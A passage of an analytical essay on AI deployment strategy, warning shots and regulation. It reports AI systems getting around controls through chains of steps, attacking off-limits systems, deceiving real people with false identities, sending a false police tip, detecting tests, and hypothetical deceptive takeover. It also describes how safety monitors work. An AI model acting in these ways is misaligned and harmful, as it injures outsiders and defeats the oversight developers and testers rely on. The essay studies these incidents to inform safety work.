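4. They correct its faults or withdraw it.
5. They use the lessons to build and test the next system.

The first four steps protect people from the current system. The fifth step, applying what was learned to a more capable system, is where the plan depends on gradual change. A lesson is of little use if the next system fails in a different way or arrives before anyone has finished learning from the last one.

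### OpenAI's "continuous world"

In 2025 OpenAI explained why it now expects the first AGI to be one of many systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It had previously expected a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to one that transforms the world.

OpenAI reasoned that if AI progress came in one leap, developers could only practice for it by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It said this was why it withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. But if progress is continuous, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, so releasing it helps safety.

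OpenAI barely defends this premise. Its evidence is that AI models have grown steadily more useful over the years. It does not say how big a step would be too big, or what might break the trend. It also warns that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which weakens the case for learning from each release.

The argument about pace has a bigger gap, because OpenAI says iterative deployment gives society time to adapt but does not estimate how much time society needs. Small steps give people time only if enough time passes between them, and OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years. It expects AGI eventually to leave the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s.

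### Was GPT-2 an exception?

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He said the model's release, which he had worked on, was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and denied that a belief in sudden AGI had played any part in it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

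The record supports Brundage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, about three months apart. The smallest, released in February 2019, had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, within a few months. It said the plan could change if people misused the version it had just released, or because of what its research partners found.

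OpenAI's partners studied how the model might be misused. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found its text, and the average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the May version to 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and it released the full model.

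Releasing the small versions first made particular sense because OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it, though it could still hold back the next size.

Brundage mainly worried about the burden of proof. If OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm caused by a mistaken theory, its staff may come to need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything. Jack Clark, who worked with Brundage on *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), has since drawn a more critical lesson and, in a passage that Willison quotes, warns against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. That warning applies better to laws, which are hard to repeal, than to a company's decision to wait nine months. Some researchers thought even that delay was excessive, but it ended on schedule and produced evidence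 that nobody had at the start.

### Google DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

Google DeepMind defends its version of the premise at much greater length. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general AI abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, safety researchers can prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring and leave more distant ones for later.

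The paper gives four reasons to believe this:

- Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Solving one problem usually exposes another that holds back overall progress.
- Researchers can roughly predict scores on broad tests. In one study, forecasts for models trained with ten times more computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. In another, they came within 1 point for the average of 17 tasks.
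- Sudden gains on single tasks happen, but most are smaller than 50 points. The paper found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct, and its two examples both involved roughly ten times more computing power.
- Specific theories of how a future jump might happen look weak, although the paper takes seriously the idea that some level of reasoning could unlock many abilities at once.

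This is decent evidence against a jump in all abilities at once, but weaker evidence against a jump in one dangerous ability, which a broad average could hide. An error of 20 points is also large if a safeguard is due to start at a particular score. DeepMind admits some of these problems. For instance, some sudden gains disappear when researchers count partial progress, but people may care only whether the system can do the whole task. Someone outside the company could also find a new technique that suddenly makes a widely used model much more capable.

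DeepMind's plan can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. As progress becomes less predictable, developers need wider safety margins and more emergency work, until adequate protection becomes impractical. In the paper's extreme example, AI advances in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. DeepMind thinks developers would very likely have missed some major problem in that case. It says it would have to rethink its plan from the beginning if a wholly new approach to building AI replaced the current one.

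Continuity in this sense allows very fast change. According to the paper, there is a "significant chance" of a large jump within a short calendar time once AI can do expert research on AI. But the assumption would still hold, because research effort would have jumped too. To keep up, DeepMind would have AI do much of the safety research as well.

DeepMind's approach allows for fast progress, but it requires safety research to speed up as much as capabilities research. DeepMind expects this to happen at first, because both kinds of research involve tasks such as writing code and running experiments, but it finds the longer run hard to predict. Even if it is right, AI would not speed up legislatures, courts or people's careers as much. DeepMind defends its premise much better than OpenAI does, but that premise would protect only those who can respond as fast as an AI laboratory.

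### How OpenAI corrected a flattering model

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows the cycle working. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

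OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and some were researching related problems, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers were more concerned with the model's tone.

Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI staff saw from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. They reduced the problem that night by giving the model new instructions, and restored the old version about five days after the rollout began. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, decided that bad behavior could block a launch even if users liked the model, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also learned that many more people than a year before were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no test of the model alone could have shown.

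This fault was easy to detect and correct. The flattery was not concealed, so anyone could recognize it by reading an answer, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could restore the previous version because it had kept a copy and ran the model on its own servers. A few days' delay probably did limited harm, though restoring the old model could not help anyone who had already acted on the flattering model's bad advice.

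Small trials are good at catching common faults but much less likely to catch rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every ten million conversations. A trial of 100,000 conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. If 500 million people then had one conversation each per week, it would occur about 50 times a week, and people might discover it only after it had harmed someone.

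A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 recognized conventional tests almost every time and mistook real conversations for tests in 5.4 percent of cases.

### When lessons do not carry over

In the same research, OpenAI tested how well developers can predict a new model's behavior from conversations with an old one. It took past conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write another. It counted 20 kinds of bad behavior in the new answers, then compared the results with the new model's behavior after release. The research covered about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

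The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. But in the cases where behavior changed substantially, the predictions were still more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. So even for closely related models, observing the current system was a poor guide to the next one unless researchers could also run the next one in realistic conditions.

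OpenAI attributes much of the error to imperfect simulation, which it expects to improve. A harder problem is that people give more capable models different work. Old conversations don't include tasks that nobody gave the old model because it would have failed at them.

In 2026, OpenAI tried out a long-running model with its own staff. The trial went wrong partly because OpenAI's controls had seemed adequate with earlier models, which usually stopped when they met a restriction. The new model kept looking for a way around. Many of the controls judged one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the work.

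OpenAI rightly counts this as a success for iterative deployment, since staff found the problem while few people had access. The episode also supports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that AI progress includes "phase changes", after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the likely examples. A future increase in ability could both defeat the safeguards and make their failure more dangerous.

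Some lessons carry over to stronger models. After an incident during testing in 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack off-limits systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials. Astra, a more capable successor, never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent. These results show improvement on failures that OpenAI already knew about. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, which a more capable model is likely to introduce.

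### The public gets the most capable systems last

In 2019 OpenAI released the weakest version of GPT-2 first, but anyone could soon use every version. By 2026 developers were restricting their models' most dangerous abilities to their own staff and selected customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use. For Astra, much of the work took place during research and internal use.

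On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September the company had concluded that Astra met that standard, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but give its advanced cyber abilities first to a small group that, according to Fortune (2026), included the U.S. government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

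Anthropic made a similar choice. It at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In June it released a model of that class, Fable 5, with safeguards. Vetted users could get Mythos 5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) found no clear timeline for expanding that access. The later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic can therefore learn from public use about most of what the model does, but not about its restricted abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

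The Trump administration wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access one customer at a time, Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

Restricting access is sensible when a mistake could be disastrous. Mowshowitz notes that developers can take more risks with a closed release because they have better options if something goes wrong. But restricting access also removes part of the intended benefit of iterative deployment. DeepMind counts on a model's many users to discover abilities that its developer has missed, and a few hundred testers will discover fewer. The rest of society cannot adapt to a system it has not seen. If the developer or a rival later releases the system's abilities to everyone, the public faces a bigger jump than if they had arrived gradually.

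Independent researchers also lose access to evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data about advanced models is often available only to the companies that built them, because users' conversations are private. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began letting four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company in November 2026. These organizations can examine systems that the public cannot, but they cannot replace millions of people using a model in ways its developer did not expect.

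A dangerous model can also do harm before any customer has it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company now uses automated systems to monitor its most capable models during much of their training and testing, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A response within about an hour is much faster than any public institution's. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

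### Less time between releases

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. That made three launches in five weeks, compared with one every three months for GPT-2.

Frequent releases are not dangerous in themselves. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often with minor changes. Some of OpenAI's launches in 2026 were cheaper or faster versions of an existing model, and OpenAI may learn a good deal from those at little risk. But Trager doubted that the differences between OpenAI's systems would always be minor.

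A lesson from one release helps with the next only if the developer can turn it into a safeguard before then. If that takes five months, a developer that releases a more capable model every three months will release one without the safeguard, and a developer that releases one every month will release four. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery in days, which would be soon enough on either schedule. The outside studies of GPT-2 took months, so on the monthly schedule they would not have finished before the next release.

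The dates alone do not prove that competition caused the faster pace, but a company that waits to study its last model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz adds that each release also affects rivals, who can copy some of what the new model does and may get used to releasing their own models as soon as they are ready.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence that competition does not always prevent developers from slowing down. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, despite what it called great cost. But it acted after a serious incident, and the delays lasted only weeks.

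### Is it safest to start soon and go slowly?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought the safest path was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI would arrive soon and then improve gradually. If they are right, releasing systems early is safer than waiting.

People who hold this view accept that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better, but they argue that it is less likely for two reasons. First, companies can more easily agree to slow down together while only a few of them lead the field. Second, the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, so if developers waited and then made a breakthrough, they could apply it at once to a huge number of idle chips, and AI would improve very quickly. Using the chips as they become available spreads the improvement over more years.

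They also consider time during takeoff more valuable than time before it. Safety researchers could experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and legislators tend to act only when they can see a problem. Developers could have each generation of AI help make the next one safe, which is more likely to work if the generations differ only a little.

Suppose that starting the takeoff now rather than in six months would make it three months longer. Developers would give up six months of preparation to gain three months of work with powerful systems. That is worthwhile only if each of the later months is worth more than two of the earlier ones. This may well be true for experiments on AI behavior, but a state replacing its unemployment software gets about the same value from a month whenever it comes.

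A more basic objection is that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff, because how fast AI improves once it can do AI research depends largely on the technology. If AI speeds up its own development, as DeepMind thinks plausible, developers may give up the earlier months without gaining the valuable later ones.

Early releases can also undermine the conditions that make the argument attractive. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that greatly increased interest and spending on AI. More money buys more chips, which add to the stock of computing power that starting early was supposed to use up. It also attracts more developers, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

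The argument works best as a reason to study existing systems and is a weak reason to build more powerful ones sooner. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. He argues that AI is improving exponentially, so a company that waits for obvious harm before slowing down will inevitably act too late. OpenAI did stop some of its training in 2026 before Astra had harmed anyone, and it needed only weeks to put new safeguards in place. Stopping for a year to develop a safeguard would be much harder, especially if rivals kept releasing new models.

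## Learning from early accidents

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after a serious incident. Many people who worry about AI hope that governments and the public would react the same way to an early accident. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning a limited harm or near miss from AI that leads people to act before a much larger harm occurs. Waiting for a warning shot works only if small accidents come before large ones and leave enough time to respond, but it appeals to people who find strict controls on AI hard to justify today.

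### Five conditions

For an accident to prevent a larger one, all of the following has to happen:

1. An AI system causes a limited harm or a near miss.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone establishes that AI was responsible.
4. People with the power to act read it as a sign of worse to come.
5. They take the right action in time.

If each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The 70 percent is invented, but the example shows how a plan can be likely to fail even though each step is likely to work.

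In practice the steps are not independent, because a blatant accident is easier to detect, to trace to AI and to take seriously. Suppose that half of all possible accidents are blatant, with a 95 percent chance of passing each step, and half are subtle, with a 45 percent chance. The average chance at each step is still 70 percent, but the chance of passing all five rises to about 40 percent, nearly all of it from the blatant accidents. Dependence between the steps can also lower the chance, since an early accident may look too trivial to matter and one terrible enough to convince everyone may come too late.

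People may also get more than one chance to learn. If ten separate accidents each had a 17 percent chance of leading to the right action, the probability that at least one did would be 84 percent. With three accidents, it would be 42 percent. Fast progress probably leaves room for fewer small accidents before a decisive one. Extra chances also help much less if people dismiss every accident for the same reason.

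### Whether small failures come first

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects small failures before large ones. In an online exchange that began in 2020, Shah argued that people who deceive others lie about small things rather than waiting until they can take over the world, and some get caught. Shah thought an AI system with the wrong goals would probably do the same, unless its abilities jumped straight from harmless to decisive.

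Shah gave rough probabilities for several kinds of warning, assuming that progress has no jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time widely used AI systems can deliberately cause the level of harm involved.

| Kind of warning | Shah's probability |
|---|---|
| Some real damage, mostly to reputation and trust | 95 percent |
| Harm comparable to a crime, such as embezzling money | 90 percent |
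| Major damage that would be huge news | 60 percent |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20 percent |

Evan Hubinger, whose essay had started the exchange, was much less hopeful about deception. Hubinger expected developers to produce most AI systems by copying or adapting a few originals, so the systems might share flaws. If one was secretly working against its users, nearly all might be, and they could wait and act together. Shah doubted this, because developers train systems for very different tasks and the systems need not end up with the same wrong goals.

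Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, argued that there could be no warnings even if every ability improved gradually. He distinguished the ability to take over from the ability to deceive and the ability to judge whether a takeover would succeed. If AI systems become good at deception and judgment first, they will behave well until they can take over, so the first attempt anyone sees will succeed. Similarly, a ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny because the sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, even though discontent has grown slowly for months.

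Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but considered this fairly unimportant because smaller deceptions would still give warning. Kokotajlo thought that small deceptions would make institutions only moderately more careful. He also used "warning shot" to mean an event that caused deaths or millions of dollars in losses, while Shah counted anything that could create agreement among experts, including a laboratory failure. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how people would respond to small failures.

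### A near miss can reassure people

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that people would recognize a warning. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, and that no observation settles the matter. Because the worst, by definition, did not happen, one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry after a warning shot has therefore said little about which events would convince them.

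Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behavior, people shared jokes about it, and later reports of similar behavior in other models seemed like old news. Gwern expects early attempts at manipulation to look similarly clumsy, since a system too weak to do harm will usually also be too weak to look frightening.

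Accident investigators call the underlying pattern the normalization of deviance. People break a safety rule or ignore a fault, nothing bad happens, and they take this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. After a disaster, investigators find a long series of warnings that everyone had grown used to.

Gwern is right that the facts of a near miss do not determine what people conclude from it. But organizations can decide in advance how to treat certain events, so that the conclusion depends less on whether anyone felt alarmed. For example, a hospital can investigate every wrong dose, including those that did no harm. Such a rule would not cover a completely unexpected kind of failure, which is a serious limitation with AI.

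### The British test of July 2026

A real case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, in simulated computer networks. Staff had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse and connected the exercise to the open internet, as was normal for such tests.

In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several of the actions nearly succeeded and were stopped by vigilant people.

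The actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They published their report on August 4. The institute had no system for monitoring the exercise as it ran. Such a system could have alerted staff sooner.

AISI also said it had allowed open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. A related sign had come on July 21, four days before the actions began, when AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A precaution that was adequate for one generation of models had become inadequate for the next, as with OpenAI's long-running model.

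This incident supports Shah's view because an AI system deceived real people, without being told to, before it was capable enough to succeed. The incident doesn't refute Kokotajlo's argument, which concerns systems that can judge when to wait.

### Did the model think it was a game?

AISI's first evidence was mixed on whether Mythos 5 believed everything was part of the exercise, which would be the most natural reason to dismiss the incident. In some runs, incorrect instructions also led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but it broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions too.

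In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make attacks less frequent.

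Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers count such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such a rule could keep people from explaining away each incident. But the new evidence was also simulated, so it cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

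Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic published it on October 23, the same day as AISI's analysis and almost three months after AISI had stopped the test.

### What changed, and what happened meanwhile

AISI no longer allows internet access by default, and staff must now justify it for each test. It said it would monitor tests as they ran, check that the tasks were solvable and audit earlier tests for behavior it might have missed. On October 1, about nine weeks after the incident, it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

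New models came out during those nine weeks. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This may have been unrelated to the incident, but it meant that AISI, which had detected the behavior, could not check the next version for it before release.

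On September 28, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra never attacked off-limits systems in a test that OpenAI had built after a different incident. So OpenAI had apparently corrected the failure it was testing for while a related one became more common. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations than Mythos 5 had, but they also more often said they were being tested, so part of the improvement could disappear outside a test.

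### Failures that took longer to find

Anthropic found some of its own incidents much more slowly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

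Anthropic disclosed three of these cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January. Collecting material for an upcoming review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped staff find those records in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

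Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking an action as it happens nearly eliminates the response lag, but only for the kinds of behavior the system recognizes.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder incidents on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Claude had sent forms it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw and bypassed access limits. Anthropic called the impact minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

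Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when, on July 18, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police's website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The Business Times reported that the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

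| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions against outsiders in AISI's test | July 25 to 28 | AISI noticed on July 28 | Limits on internet access, plans for live monitoring |
| Access to an outside system by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August | A far wider search of past records |
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 18 | Police heard on October 7 | Changes to training, no live internet in internal evaluations |

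The false tip did little damage, but it shows how fragile the second and third conditions are. The police had the message in their files for almost twelve weeks, and nothing led them to suspect that an AI had written it. They depended on the company to find the error and report it. If a careless developer or a private person had been running the model, the tip would probably still be unexplained spam.

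Minor incidents can still be useful to researchers, though it takes much more to persuade a government to restrict a profitable technology. Anthropic has collected cases of AI agents altering records or hiding a code change, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. This helps with failures that resemble the recorded ones, even if the public never hears of them.

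### Why aviation learns from crashes

Commercial aviation meets most of the five conditions. A crash is hard to miss, and investigators can recover the wreckage and the flight recorders. They know which aircraft share the faulty part, and regulators can ground them all. Even a terrible crash leaves the rest of the fleet and the organizations that run it intact. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits such investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours.

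Even so, aviation sometimes responds too slowly. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Investigators soon suspected the software, and Boeing began working on a fix, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, before the fix was ready. The two crashes killed 346 people. The first four conditions had largely been met, but the response took longer than the 132 days between the crashes.

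Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement emphasizes understanding why an accident happened. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They also worked out that it had spread so fast because the cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and they could then build a safer spacecraft. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

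This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because AISI and Anthropic did investigate the 2026 incidents in detail and could read everything the models had written, as crash investigators can replay a cockpit recording. But Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for its actions, so its written reasoning was not reliable evidence of the cause. Investigators identified faulty instructions and open internet access, and AISI changed both, but they could not identify a faulty part of the model and replace it.

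### Why Covid-19 did not have the same effect

The Covid-19 pandemic was a far larger shock than any airplane crash, yet it led to much weaker safeguards against the next one. Dangerous pathogens had escaped from laboratories fairly regularly, and some biosecurity experts had worried for years that lax safety rules might lead to a pandemic, particularly in research that makes viruses more infectious or deadlier. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the possibility that such an escape had started the pandemic could have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025, the United States seemed inclined to stop funding this research, but there was little international coordination.

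The supplement argues for halting advanced AI development and treats the benefits of risky virus research as negligible, a view many virologists dispute. But its example shows which conditions for learning from an accident were missing. Detection succeeded, since everyone knew there was a pandemic. But nobody could establish its origin, and the question became a political dispute. People who blamed a laboratory wanted different precautions from people who blamed infected animals. No authority could stop risky research worldwide in the way that regulators can ground an aircraft.

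South Korea did better after an earlier outbreak. In 2015, MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, killed 38 people there, and one of the problems was the slow supply of tests. The government then changed the law so it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first commercial Covid-19 test in early February 2020. People agreed on the cause, and the remedy was specific and within one government's power.

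AI resembles aviation in some respects and pandemics in others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and check its records to see what the model did. But no regulator can take every model with the same fault out of service, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If someone used AI to help create a pathogen, investigators might never learn that AI had been involved.

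### Preparing the response beforehand

Even a warning that everyone believes can lead to the wrong response. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was bad people, and that they needed to build stronger AI quickly for defense. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the United States responded to the September 11, 2001, attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

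People can prepare a better response to an AI accident in the same way. They can decide in advance which events would call for action, who would make the decisions, what that person would do in the first day and the first month, and who must report an incident and how quickly. Without such a plan, a law drafted after the accident may arrive later than the next generation of models. A plan that shortened the fifth step from two years to two months could allow the response to come in time.

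People who have a plan ready may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence so they can use it, and after a few false alarms fewer people will listen. Stating in advance what conditions would justify using the plan reduces this risk, because others can check whether an event meets them. Preparation does not depend on a particular forecast, and much of it, such as good records and quick reporting, would be useful even if no larger accident came.

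### Harm without an accident

All of this assumes there will be an event to respond to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a danger that involves no such event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

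This can happen without any AI system deceiving or attacking anyone. A firm automates one department, and a ministry begins to rely on AI for advice. Each decision may be sensible for those who make it, and those who refuse may lose to competitors who don't. Losses of human influence in one area then add to losses in another. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that favor it over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and often answer to them less. The researchers think people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not regain it.

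Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was unlikely if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its operators intended. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and help them prevent it. Greenblatt worried more about a small group using obedient AI to seize power, which would require different precautions.

The reply is convincing for people who still have money, votes that count and a capable AI system of their own, but less so for workers whose influence came mainly from being hard to replace. An honest AI adviser could tell these workers that their bargaining power was disappearing, but it could not restore that power, and an equally obedient system would be doing their jobs for their employers.

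A government that waited for a warning shot would have nothing to react to in this case, so it would have to watch slow-moving figures instead, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. Suppose this share fell from 60 percent by half a percentage point a year, reaching 50 percent after 20 years. A rule that compared each year with the average of the previous two, as the standard test for Extended Benefits does, would never show a drop of more than 0.75 points. A rule that compared each year with a fixed starting point, and required action after a fall of five points, would take effect after ten years.

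## Regulation that follows the evidence

Legislators often wait until a harm is clear, pass a narrow rule against it and extend the rule as they learn more. They rarely commit in advance to act when a measurement passes a set threshold. For AI, this incremental approach works only if the evidence arrives while people can still use it and the law takes effect before the technology has made it outdated.

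### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong risk. When a British royal commission studied the motor car in the early 1900s, it was most concerned about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a real nuisance, which engineers later dealt with by sealing the roads. But the commissioners could hardly have known how many people cars would kill, or how far cities would spread once most families owned a car.

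Rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 25 percent for one with revenue of $20 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms or requiring less of them. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, tied a developer's duties to its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

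A rule that keeps bad products off the market may also delay good ones. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union's main AI law, lists robot-assisted surgery among the uses that face strict requirements. If those requirements delayed a good surgical system by a year, some patients would be worse off, but nobody could say which ones. The victims of a faulty system are much easier to identify, so regulators may worry about them more.

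### Too early to know, too late to change

The story of the dust comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they do, so many businesses, jobs and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

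Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

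Collingridge's dilemma would arise even if AI developed slowly. Fast progress makes it worse by shortening the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. The evidence may also be getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now detect tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

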